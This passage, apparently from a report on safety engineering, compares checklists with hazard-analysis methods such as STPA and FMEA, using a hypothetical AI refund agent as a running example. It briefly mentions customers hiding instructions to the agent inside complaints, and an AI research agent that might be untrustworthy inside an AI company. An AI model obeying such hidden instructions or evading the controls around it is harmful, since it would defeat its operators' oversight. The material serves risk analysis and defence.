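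Reviews have not settled the size of the effect. De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found only two randomised trials among 25 studies. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. All three linked the WHO checklist to fewer complications and deaths, but González Mariño rated confidence in their results as "critically low", and most of the underlying studies were observational. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), another review, notes that little research describes how teams actually complete the checklist. A hospital can probably expect fewer complications if it introduces the checklist with training and checks whether teams use it, but it may see no benefit if it only asks for completed forms.

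### Checklists for finding software faults

Software engineers also use checklists, but often to find unnoticed faults, which is closer to what an AI team needs when it examines a new design.

*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested checklists against two other ways of finding faults in software requirements. Forty-eight graduate students, in 16 teams of three, looked for faults in two documents that specified what a piece of software should do. Some students read *ad hoc*, with no particular method. Others used a checklist of questions about common types of fault. The rest used *scenarios*, in which each team member followed a different procedure to search for one type of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent data.

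The students with a checklist found no more faults than those who read without a method. The scenario readers found about a third more than either group. They did better on the faults their own procedure targeted and no worse on the others. The researchers had built the scenarios from the checklist, so broader coverage does not explain the difference. The scenarios probably worked better because they gave each reader a way to search and divided the work among the team.

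The subjects in that experiment were students, but Porter and Votta later got similar results with professional developers. Some other research groups repeated the experiment and found no clear advantage for scenarios, so the one-third improvement may not apply elsewhere. The result for checklists is still a useful warning, because a reader who doesn't know how to look for a missing function can easily answer "yes" to a question such as "Are all the functions specified?"

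The quality of the questions matters too. Robyn Lutz, a software engineer who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied 387 software errors found during testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The dangerous errors often came from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft, or from missing or wrong requirements. In *Targeting Safety-Related Errors During Software Requirements Analysis* (1993), Lutz based a safety checklist on these findings. Its questions include what the software should do if an expected input never arrives or a value is outside its normal range.

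An engineer could apply these questions to the refund agent by asking what the software should do if the payment service doesn't confirm a refund. If it tries again, the customer may be refunded twice. Lutz concluded that the checklist would reduce safety-related errors, but the evidence came from errors already recorded on spacecraft projects. This shows that the questions fit past errors. A trial on new projects would better test whether engineers find such errors in time.

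### What checklists changed in AI research

AI researchers have more experience with checklists than AI product teams do, because large conferences require authors to fill them in. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, introduced a checklist on *reproducibility*, or whether other researchers could repeat the work and get the same results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that nearly 75% of accepted papers came with code that year, compared with less than 50% the year before. The conference had also begun to encourage authors to release their code, so the checklist may not explain most of the increase.

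Language technology conferences adopted a similar checklist. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), the earlier study that Jinnath and Zhao cite, analysed the responses. After the checklist was introduced, more papers reported details that others would need to repeat an experiment, such as the settings used in training. Only 46% of submissions promised to release their code. Reviewers rated those submissions as more reproducible, but a high rating does not show that the results can be reproduced.

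The later responsible-research checklist that Jinnath and Zhao examined covers risks and ethics as well, and many of its answers were short, empty or contradictory. The contrast with reproducibility may be partly due to the kinds of questions asked. An author can list training settings in a few minutes, and a reader can see whether they are there. Thinking through how people might misuse a model takes longer, and a reviewer can't easily tell whether the author has done it.

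At NeurIPS in 2024, authors volunteered 234 papers to test a language-model assistant that compared each paper with its checklist answers before submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg et al., 2024) reports that more than 70% of survey respondents found the assistant useful, and 70% expected to revise their paper or their answers. Some complained that it was inaccurate or too strict. The researchers also showed that authors could get better scores without improving the paper, by inventing justifications.

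Models have improved greatly since 2024 and would probably make fewer mistakes now. But a model given only the document still can't determine whether the author ran the experiment it describes. Similarly, an AI assistant at the online shop could flag a test result missing from the release checklist, but it would need access to the test logs to check whether a reported result is real.

All these studies measure what authors wrote. No study appears to have linked an AI checklist, for research or for products, to fewer harms. Such a study would be difficult because serious harms are rare, companies don't always disclose them, and a team that chooses to use a checklist may be more careful than one that doesn't. A large company could still copy the Norwegian design by introducing a checklist to its product teams in random order. It could then compare counts of problems such as confirmed complaints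 or unauthorised payments before and after each team started using the checklist.

### When a checklist is likely to work

Checklists have worked most clearly where people already knew the steps were effective. Doctors knew that clean skin and timely antibiotics prevent infections, and the programmes got them to act on this more often. Few steps in AI development have comparable evidence of effectiveness. The shop knows that software should hold large refunds until a reviewer approves them, so that step belongs on a checklist, but the shop knows of no step that will reliably make the refund agent fair.

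The evidence that checklists need to be short is mixed. A press release from the Harvard School of Public Health, *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*, stresses that medical checklists must be short, simple and carefully tested. Pilots' habit of rushing through long lists supports keeping them short, but the long surgical list that ran from before the operation to discharge also had good results. It spread its items over many stages of care, so how much people have to get through at each pause probably matters more than the list's total length.

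The pause for a checklist needs to come at a moment that people cannot easily miss. The Northwest crew relied on passing a familiar part of the airport as their cue, while a surgical team can stop immediately before the first cut. Software can make the pause even harder to miss, because the release system can block a release until someone enters the results, although it can't ensure that the person reads them carefully.

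Checklists may also work better if their users help to design them. Madaio and colleagues cite a review of surgical checklists that found that checklists were used more and results were better when staff took part. In the Ontario study, however, results did not vary substantially between types of checklist, but only nine hospitals had written their own, so the study could easily have missed a difference. Involving users is still worthwhile because they know which items they would be tempted to skip.

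Finally, someone must be able to stop the work. In Michigan, nurses could halt a procedure when a doctor skipped a step. No study has isolated the effect of this power. It also has to hold up under commercial pressure. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 188 people. Degani and Wiener quote an earlier memo in which a manager had urged staff to put pressure on the first officer if he wasn't "moving fast enough".

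The shop could meet all these conditions with a checklist of a handful of items, used before each release. The engineers and the reviewer would draft it together, and the head of payments could block the agent's release. As pilots are advised to do, the person answering "Has the payment hold passed its test?" would give the result, "no unapproved payments in 300 attempts on this version", instead of "yes". The checklist would make the test harder to forget, but it could not include a failure that nobody at the shop had thought of.

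## What does hazard analysis find, and how?

A hazard analysis is meant to find failures that nobody has thought of yet. It can't guarantee this, because people still have to do the thinking, but it gives them questions to ask about each part of the system in turn. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that industry uses more than 100 methods, though analysts apply only a few regularly. Four well-known methods use quite different questions.

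### Four methods and their questions

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers divide the system into parts, ask how each part can fail, and trace the effect up through the system. They often score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 125. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) scored a collision-avoidance system for cars this way. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking got 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker imitating a measurement device got 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, the lowest on the list, although the severity was the same. Sulaman and colleagues warn that such numbers can mislead, since a team working down the list would reach the attacker last because of one guess about likelihood.

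Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, works in the opposite direction. Engineers start with one unwanted event and work out which combinations of smaller events would cause it, joining them with AND and OR. For a refund above the shop's limit to go out without approval, the agent must send the instruction AND the software that holds large payments must let it through. The software lets it through if its code has a fault OR somebody has stolen the reviewer's login. The tree therefore has two *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations that cause the event: a bad instruction with faulty code, and a bad instruction with a stolen login.

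Fault trees can also be used to estimate failure rates. If the agent sends a bad instruction in 1 of 100 conversations and the hold misses 1 bad instruction in 1,000, an unapproved payment goes out in about 1 of 100,000 conversations. This is true only if the two failures are independent. If the agent and the hold rely on the same list of earlier refunds, one missing entry could cause both to fail at once. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and it can make the real rate many times higher than the estimate.

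In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team, usually of five or six people, takes each flow in a design and applies guide words to it, such as "more", "less", "none" and "reversed". For the flow of refunds, "more" suggests a refund larger than the price, "none" suggests a claim that never gets an answer, and "reversed" suggests that the shop charges the customer a second time instead of refunding them. The guide words are crude, so the results depend heavily on what the team knows.

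System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts take each *control action*, a command from one part of the system to another, and ask when it would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe even when nothing has broken, as probably happened when NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. According to a presentation on the website of INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, sensors in the lander's legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Its requirements did not mention false signals, so it did what its programmers had specified. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) attributes the crash to a wrong *process model*, the controller's internal picture of whatever it controls.

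| Method | Question | What the team has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How can this part fail? | A worksheet listing each failure with its cause, effect and score |
| Fault tree | What combinations cause this event? | A diagram and a list of minimal cut sets |
| HAZOP | What if this flow is more, less or reversed? | A table of deviations with their causes and consequences |
| STPA | When is this control action unsafe? | A diagram of who controls what, a list of unsafe control actions and scenarios that explain them |

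### STPA on the refund agent

STPA has four steps. The analysts begin with the losses that the shop and its customers want to avoid. The shop could pay money it doesn't owe, a customer could go without money the shop owes them, or private information could reach someone who doesn't need it. The matching hazards are that refunds on an order exceed what the shop owes, a valid claim stays unpaid, and staff can open a conversation they don't need to read.

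Next, the analysts draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. A small version for the refund agent fits in a table.

| Controller | Control action | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Sends a refund instruction | The customer's messages and the order record |
| Payment hold | Releases a payment or holds it for review | The amount of the refund |
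| Reviewer | Approves or refuses a held refund | The claim and part of the conversation |
| Head of payments | Sets the limit and the number of reviewers | The length of the queue and the number of approvals |

The analysts then check each control action for four kinds of unsafe control action. The table shows this check for two of the control actions.

| When is it unsafe? | Refund instruction | Reviewer's approval |
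|---|---|---|
| Not given | The shop owes the customer money, but the agent sends nothing | A valid claim waits and nobody approves it |
| Given | The shop has already refunded the order | The claim is false |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The warehouse has not yet received the returned goods | The customer's bank has already returned the money |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply to a single payment | A standing approval for one customer remains in force after the case closes |

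At this stage the analysts don't consider how likely each case is or whether the shop already has a control for it. This keeps them from dismissing a case too early, but it also produces long lists. The full control structure has four controllers, and a real system would have many more.

The last step is to write scenarios that explain why each unsafe control action might happen. This step has less guidance than the four kinds of unsafe control action provide, so it depends more on the analyst. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write the scenarios because new practitioners can get stuck here. A fixed structure also helps reviewers find gaps.

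### Three refunds for one order

One cell in the table describes the agent refunding an order that the shop has already refunded. Suppose the shop still used the first wording of its approval rule, which requires a reviewer only for single refunds above £200. Suppose also that the order record shows a refund only when the bank confirms it, five days later.

A customer buys a coat for £200 and reports on Monday that it arrived torn, and the agent issues a £200 refund. The money hasn't arrived by Wednesday, so the customer writes again. The agent starts a new conversation, finds a report of a torn coat but no record of a refund, and issues another £200. The same thing happens on Friday. The shop has now refunded £600 for a £200 coat, though the customer may have been honest every time.

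The failure comes from how the parts of the system interact, not from a fault in any one of them. The agent followed its instructions, the hold correctly classed all three payments as within the £200 limit, the payment service carried out valid instructions, and the order record updated on schedule. But the agent relies on a record that can be five days out of date, and no part counts the payments already on their way.

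An experienced engineer might notice this without STPA. Even the shop's later rule, which limits the total refunded on an order, will fail in the same way if the hold reads earlier refunds from the same order record, because the record will show a total of £0 on both Wednesday and Friday. To prevent this, the hold must count every payment it has released, whether or not the bank has confirmed it. A team using FMEA could also discover the problem by listing "out of date" as a failure of the order record. The team could easily leave that out, though, because the record is working as its designers intended.

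### When human review becomes routine

In another cell, the reviewer approves a false claim. The control structure suggests a cause less obvious than a careless reviewer or a clever fraudster.

With 40 large requests a day, one reviewer has twelve minutes for each. If sales grow until there are 160, the reviewer has only three minutes for each, but reading a conversation properly takes six. The reviewer could let the queue grow, but customers would complain and the head of payments would notice. Skimming causes no visible problems, because most claims are honest, so most quick approvals are correct, and the reviewer rarely hears about the wrong ones. After a few months, the reviewer may be approving nearly everything without reading it.

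The head of payments receives figures for queue length and approvals, and both look good. Careful review of 160 cases would produce much the same figures, so they give no reason to hire anyone.

The analysis leads to two changes. The head of payments should also receive the results of the shop's test with planted false claims. The software should give each reviewer at most 80 cases a day, which allows six minutes per case, and hold the rest. This cap would make valid claims wait longer, which is another of the shop's hazards. STPA can't determine how long a wait is acceptable, but it shows that the shop needs to decide on the number of reviewers, the waiting time and the risk of wrong payments together.

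### From findings to design

McDermid and colleagues explain that hazard analyses shape a design through *derived safety requirements*, which may call for a new function, a backup, or more rigorous work on a critical part. The requirement to count unconfirmed payments is an example. The shop could not have derived it from the principle of human oversight, because it depends on how quickly one database updates.

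A hazard log keeps such requirements from getting lost. Both failures belong under the same hazard, that refunds exceed what the shop owes.

| Log entry | Repeated refunds | Routine approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The order record is up to five days out of date | The reviewer has too little time for each case |
| Requirement | The hold counts every payment it has released | No reviewer gets more than 80 cases a day |
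| Test | Make three claims on one order within a week | Send 200 large claims in one day and count the cases each reviewer gets |
| Owner | Lead payments engineer | Head of payments |
| Remaining risk | One customer makes false claims on several orders | Valid claims wait longer in busy periods |

Engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to reduce its risk. Here, the shop could eliminate this cause by updating the order record as soon as the hold releases a payment. Feakins and colleagues explain that a named owner must then either accept the remaining risk or pay for more controls. British safety regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means the owner may stop when further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

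A safety case turns the results into an argument. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a way to build one directly from STPA. The top claim would be that the refund agent is acceptably safe for this shop. Below it are claims that the shop prevents each loss, and below those are claims about each hazard, unsafe control action and cause. Each chain of claims ends in evidence, such as the result of making three refund claims in a week. If the shop later changes its database, the engineers can follow the chains to find which claims to recheck.

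A safety case can be well structured and still miss a hazard, so Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include *defeaters* in their templates. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, for example that the analysts left out hazards or that the tests covered too little. Writing the doubts down forces the team to respond to them. Otherwise a safety case can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms a decision the organisation has already made.

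### Do different methods find different hazards?

Studies that count the results support STPA, but more modestly than its advocates do. Slides for the *UMich Aero Lecture*, for example, state that controlled studies show it finds more causal scenarios than older techniques. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favors it over functional hazard analysis, an older method that starts from a system's functions.

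Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. The researchers matched 11 of the STPA hazards to 13 of the FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards were broader. The other 11 STPA hazards and the other eight FMEA hazards had no match, so the two methods together found 30 distinct hazards.

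The differences reflect the questions analysts ask under each method. Only STPA found that the car might brake unnecessarily, which is a control action given at the wrong moment, and only FMEA found that an attacker might imitate a measurement device. Neither found a hazard from human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input. STPA's clearest advantage was that it described causes in more detail and more often included delayed or missing signals between parts.

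These results support the objection that STPA mainly finds different causes, not many more hazards. But they come from one system and one analyst per method. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience, whereas the researchers describe the STPA analyst's experience in the field as limited, so the choice of analyst might have affected the counts as much as the method did.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner partly avoided this problem by running a controlled experiment. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups and gave them the control software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group applied FMEA, fault trees and STPA, using each method on a different system, and wrote a list of safety requirements for the software.

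| Method | Average share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA in about 23% more time, so the extra time alone doesn't explain the difference. STPA may even have been at a disadvantage, since its groups used nearly all of their two-hour sessions. The students didn't find STPA significantly harder to understand or use than FMEA.

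This is better evidence for STPA than the car study, but it has limits. There were only three lists per method, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. The researchers counted a trivial requirement the same as one that prevents a crash. The shares add up to 100%, which suggests that they counted a requirement twice if it was found with two methods. If so, we can't tell from the experiment how many requirements would have been found only with STPA.

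The strongest evidence is for using more than one method. In the car study, adding FMEA to STPA raised the number of hazards found from 22 to 30. Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies not to rely on a single technique. The shop should probably start with STPA, because its two worst surprises came from interactions, and then use FMEA on the payment hold, where a plain software fault could be expensive.

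### Hazard analysis in AI teams

Few AI teams seem to use any of these methods formally. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed eight people whose work involved possible harms from AI systems: four in industry, three consultants and a university teacher. All eight thought it was important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal process that their company used and tracked.

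Some obstacles were practical. One interviewee had developed a new method of hazard analysis and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. Another said that a team has to start again as soon as it finishes a review. Teams kept their records in spreadsheets, which made it hard to trace a hazard to the part of the software that controls it. One company knew about specialised software but wouldn't pay for it.

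Incentives also mattered. Formal methods were mostly limited to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because a written record could later show they had known about them. One company instead paid a bonus to employees who had reported a possible failure before it occurred.

Teams also tended to define the system too narrowly. Some examined only the model, not the product around it, and one left a designer out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". At the shop, a team like this would test the language model thoroughly but never learn that the order record is five days out of date or that the reviewer has three minutes for each case. The people who know these things work in the warehouse, accounts and customer service.

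Martelaro and colleagues conclude that teams need tools that fit into ordinary software development, keep hazards linked to the design and allow continual review. They also suggest informal activities, such as card games about what could go wrong, to involve people who aren't engineers. The interviews are only preliminary evidence. The researchers contacted 37 people through personal connections and referrals, and the eight who took part were probably more interested in hazards than most. The interviews also took place before chat assistants and AI agents became common products.

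### STPA for frontier AI

Companies that train the most capable models have more staff and money than most of these teams, but Mylius found that their safety frameworks did not describe a systematic method either. The frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. Companies can find important hazards this way, but it is difficult to tell which ones they have missed.

To show what STPA could add, Mylius applied it to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might not be trustworthy. Mylius listed the people, teams and software involved, drew the control structure, and checked the control actions for the usual four ways they can be unsafe. The demonstration covered one of 18 hazards in detail and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes.

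The causes were technical, human, organisational and operational, and some arose from missing feedback. Several were not explicit in the original sketch. Some, as with the shop's reviewer, concerned the conditions under which people make decisions, which testing the model alone would not reveal. Mylius recommends using STPA to complement capability thresholds and model evaluations, and to check whether a safety case has left something out.

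The demonstration shows that STPA can be applied to such a system, but it is weak evidence that STPA works better than the alternatives. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so any careful reader would probably have found gaps. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes. There is some earlier work on less general systems, including case studies by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon that Mylius cites.

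The usual objection is cost. Mylius answers it with a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. By their account, the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if done at the start. If they worked half-time, it took about five months of one person's time, which is cheap for a large company. But it is easier to say that an analysis would have prevented an incident after the incident has happened, and one of the Google report's two authors, Thomas, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Mylius sensibly proposes that an AI company try STPA on one threat, record the cost, and compare the results with the hazards it already knew.

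Ordinary STPA may also miss hazards that arise while developers train a model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares it with an extended version, DeepSTPA, which covers the development process and describes the machine learning in more detail. Ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. A company that trains models could use DeepSTPA, but the shop has no access to its supplier's training process.

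### Why AI strains the safety case

Better hazard analysis can only partly solve the problems with safety cases for AI. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers specify what a system should do and then show that it does so. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose AI undermines this approach because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it.

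The right answer may also be unclear. For some of the shop's refund claims, nobody can establish whether the customer or the courier broke the vase. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing such a system with whatever it replaces. The shop could claim that the agent makes no more wrong payments than its human staff did, but it would need to have measured the staff's mistakes, and the staff may have been bad at the job.

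The supplier may also change the language model without the shop's agreement, or even its knowledge, and evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. The shop can reduce this problem by making the payment hold conventional software that works the same way whatever the agent sends. The claim about unapproved payments then depends much less on the model. Claims about whether the agent treats customers fairly still depend on it, so the shop would have to test them again.

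Lee and colleagues offer templates for different types of claim, argument and evidence, and illustrate them with a government system that evaluates tenders. The templates should make safety cases easier to compare and update. But they can't reveal a hazard that the analysts have missed, and a developer could fill in a template after making all the important decisions.

Feakins and colleagues are more concerned about this late start. They also object to how developers decide what counts as a hazard. Some safety case research considers only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines by billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model pursuing the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. In older industries, engineers record the hazard first and then assess how severe it could be. This order seems better because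 the same fault may cause a small loss in one setting and a disaster in another.

The two 2026 papers differ in emphasis, but their advice is compatible. Much of an AI product is conventional software and people, for which the established methods work well. Assessing the model itself requires newer kinds of evidence, such as repeated evaluations and comparisons with a baseline.

### Can language models do some of the work?

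If cost keeps teams from analysing hazards, language models could help. STPA seems well suited to them because it divides the work into many small questions. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tested the idea with an early version of ChatGPT. They described a simple water heater to it and asked, for example, whether switching the heater on too early could make the water dangerously hot. They asked 78 such questions about three versions of the heater and judged every word of the answers.

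| Version of the heater | Answers with something correct and useful | Answers with something wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Moderate | 20 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Most complex | 25 of 44 | 29 of 44 |

ChatGPT's answers became less reliable as the system became more complex, which is when an analyst most needs help. In one, it said that the valve controlling water inflow had no effect on the tank's temperature. The standard for usefulness was also low, since a single useful passage was enough.

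These error rates are out of date. Current models are far more capable and would probably make few mistakes about a water heater. The study's more lasting weakness is that it had no comparison with analysts working alone, so it can't show whether ChatGPT saved time or helped them find more hazards. Mylius expects better models to make a real contribution, but cites a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that people should treat language models' help with safety arguments as experimental until research shows it is valid.

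For the shop, a model could quickly fill in the table of unsafe control actions and suggest causes for each. With access to the code, it could probably also find that the order record takes five days to update. It would be less likely to find that the reviewer has stopped reading the cases, unless someone gave it the reviewer's timings or asked the reviewer. If the same model writes the refund software and then analyses it, it may miss the same problem both times, a risk known as common cause failure. The shop could test an AI assistant with little effort by giving it an old design whose failures the staff already know and counting how many it finds.

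## Can a checklist replace hazard analysis?

Since 1992, American law has let chemical plants use a checklist as their hazard analysis, but only under certain conditions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, wrote its process safety rule after a series of disasters. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) lists disasters including the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people, and a 1989 accident at a Phillips 66 chemical plant, which killed 24.

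Employers covered by the rule must carry out a "process hazard analysis". OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002) lists six methods: checklists, what-if analysis (asking what would happen if something went wrong), a combination of the two, HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees. Employers may also use an equivalent method. Whichever method they use, it must suit the process, and the analysis must cover earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, human factors, and the consequences if a control fails. The team doing the analysis must include someone who knows that particular process, and a team must update the analysis at least every five years.

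A list of yes-or-no questions about equipment would therefore not be enough. For example, "Is there a relief valve?" doesn't cover what happens if the valve sticks. OSHA also did not write a list of required equipment for the whole industry. One of its earlier reports had warned that such specifications "tend to freeze technology" and might lead employers to do less for safety.

### One chemical system, two methods

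The U.S. Department of Energy's *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004), a handbook for companies that run the department's sites, applies several hazard analysis methods to the same equipment so readers can compare the results. The equipment heats liquid hydrogen fluoride, which is poisonous and corrosive, and feeds the gas to a reactor.

The checklist for this system has 14 questions, and 12 of the answers are "yes". The only "no" is for checking that delivered cylinders contained hydrogen fluoride, which nobody did because the supplier had never caused problems. Staff at a second system, which uses chlorine, had tested their cylinders ever since the supplier delivered phosgene, another poisonous gas. A checklist is useful here because staff who have never received a wrong cylinder can learn from others' experience.

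The what-if analysis of the hydrogen fluoride system has eight questions, and for five of them the answer is that a worker could die. If a cylinder corrodes through, for example, the chemical escapes and there is no safeguard. One answer on the checklist is that staff may need to inspect the equipment more often because hydrogen fluoride is corrosive, but the checklist doesn't mention a leak or what a leak would do to anyone nearby.

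The department says such gaps can arise because some hazards are too unusual to appear in standard checklists, and because a checklist may indicate that a hazard exists without describing the accidents it could cause. The examples are simplified for teaching, so the counts don't measure how much a checklist usually misses.

The combined method, what-if/checklist analysis, reduces both problems. The team first thinks up its own questions and then goes through a checklist to fill the gaps. For the hydrogen fluoride system, this added two scenarios. In one, a relief valve fails to open and the cylinder bursts. In the handbook's checklist-only analysis, the question was whether staff had inspected the relief valves on schedule, and the answer was "yes". In the combined analysis, the team considered what would happen if a valve failed anyway, and recommended a pressure alarm.

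The department also estimates how long each method takes. For each method, the table adds up the estimated time for preparation, analysis and documentation, assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks.

| Method | Small or simple system | Large or complex system |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 1 to 3 working days | 6 to 12 working days |
| What-if/checklist | 2 to 4 working days | 10 to 25 working days |
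| HAZOP | 4 to 11 working days | 17 to 54 working days |

These estimates are more than twenty years old and concern chemical plants, so only the ratios are much use for AI. The combined method takes up to about twice as long as a checklist, and HAZOP takes roughly three to four and a half times as long. The difference in cost is probably larger than the difference in time, because a whole team must attend the HAZOP sessions.

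### When a checklist could be enough

A good checklist can contain the results of a hazard analysis that someone else has done. Suppose 1,000 shops buy the same refund software and connect it to the same payment service. If each did its own analysis, most would spend days or weeks rediscovering the same hazards. One experienced team could instead analyse the software once and publish the important questions, such as whether the payment hold counts refunds the bank has not yet confirmed. A shop that had never thought of repeated refunds could then find the fault in minutes.

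Checklists also make expertise easier to share. The U.S. Department of Energy wants people with long experience of a process to write the checklist, which less experienced engineers can then apply. Checklist writers often draw on existing codes and standards. Where those standards are mature, an engineer with a checklist probably does better than one who tries to identify every hazard from scratch.

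Without a checklist, small teams would often do no hazard analysis at all, so a list that finds half of the hazards is much better for them than a thorough analysis they don't have time to do. Only one of the eight practitioners whom Martelaro and colleagues interviewed described a formal process for analysing hazards.

These arguments are convincing for a familiar product with known hazards. But they hold only if whoever wrote the list did the hazard analysis first, or at least learned from someone who had. Many AI checklists don't seem to meet this condition, because their writers started from principles such as fairness instead of studying how a particular kind of system goes wrong.

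### Novelty, interactions and false assurance

A checklist can only cover hazards its writers knew about, so it becomes less useful the more a system differs from earlier ones. If the shop had taken its questions from an older list for call centres, it might have checked that every employee has a separate login, but it would not have checked whether a customer can hide instructions to the agent in a complaint, because no human employee would have mistaken such text for an order from the manager.

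Interactions are a harder problem because there are so many of them. The Department of Energy's handbook has a matrix that pairs six materials, including ammonia, chlorine and steel, and shows a harmful effect for 11 of the 15 pairs. Ammonia and chlorine are each dangerous alone, but together they can also form an explosive. The number of pairs among n parts is n × (n − 1) ÷ 2, so a system with 20 parts has 190. A checklist's writers can include the pairs that have already caused trouble, but every new part adds pairs that nobody has tried. The shop's repeated refunds came from such a pair, the order record and the payment hold, each of which would have passed its own check.

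The last objection is that checklists can give false assurance, which one of the practitioners who worked with Madaio and colleagues had seen with security checklists. A team that has done no analysis usually knows it, but a team with a page of "yes" answers may skip the real analysis or trust a control that nobody has examined. This matters little at a small company that would never have done a hazard analysis, but much more at a large AI company that has the resources to do one and might use the checklist as a reason not to. The low cost of checklists is therefore the weakest argument for them at the companies that build the most capable systems.

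### Using a checklist before and after the analysis

Most of these objections disappear if the checklist accompanies a hazard analysis. The combined method uses a list as an input. The list can only help a team that has already thought up its own hazard scenarios, but a team that reads it first may stop thinking of scenarios when it reaches the end.

After a hazard analysis, a checklist can show whether the controls are in place. Before dangerous chemicals enter a new plant, OSHA requires the employer to confirm that the equipment matches the design, that the staff are trained, and that the recommendations from the hazard analysis have been dealt with. A checklist suits this review well, but the last item would be meaningless if nobody had done the analysis.

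In the handbook's hydrogen fluoride example, the what-if table lists sampling on delivery as a safeguard against wrong cylinders, but according to the checklist, nobody sampled the deliveries. This is probably a slip in the handbook, but real teams can make the same mistake if they rely on a written procedure without asking whether anyone follows it.

The shop could turn the results of its own analysis into a short list for each release:

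- How much did the payment hold pay out when testers made three claims on one order within a week?
- What was the largest number of cases that any reviewer received in one day last month?
- How many of the planted false claims did the reviewer approve?
- Since the last analysis, has anyone changed the language model, the order database, the payment service or the refund limit?

The first three questions check controls the shop already has. The fourth matters most, because a "yes" sends the team back to the hazard analysis. Without the fourth question, the shop could keep passing the first three long after they stopped covering the main dangers.

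### Checklists for catastrophic AI risk

Companies that train frontier models make many decisions that are too small for a full analysis but could add up to a large risk. Koessler and Schuett suggest checklists for these decisions, for example when a researcher chooses a project, changes a model's design or publishes a result. The company can reuse a checklist and include rules in it, such as when to consult management.

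Koessler and Schuett don't treat checklists as a replacement for hazard analysis. In their scheme, a company first identifies risks, then analyses their causes and controls, and finally evaluates whether the risks are acceptable. STPA belongs to the second step and checklists to the third, so a checklist mostly helps people judge risks that somebody has already described, though their checklists also contain questions that help identify risks.

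Their main worry about coverage is "unknown unknowns", the risks that nobody knew to ask about. Open-ended questions can help, but answering them takes more expertise. This considerably weakens the case for replacing hazard analysis, because a checklist that could find new hazards would take much of an analyst's skill and time to use.

In 2023, Koessler and Schuett knew of only a few checklists suitable for catastrophic risks from AI, and they describe two. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote one for researchers deciding whether to pursue a project. They assume that most projects make AI both safer and more capable, and their checklist includes indirect effects, such as more intense competition between companies. Barrett and colleagues wrote a starting point for a checklist that companies could use before developing or releasing a system. Its questions cover the type of harm, such as damage to health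 or national security, and how severe it could be, from negligible harm to multiple deaths. Koessler and Schuett think companies may need to make it more concrete.

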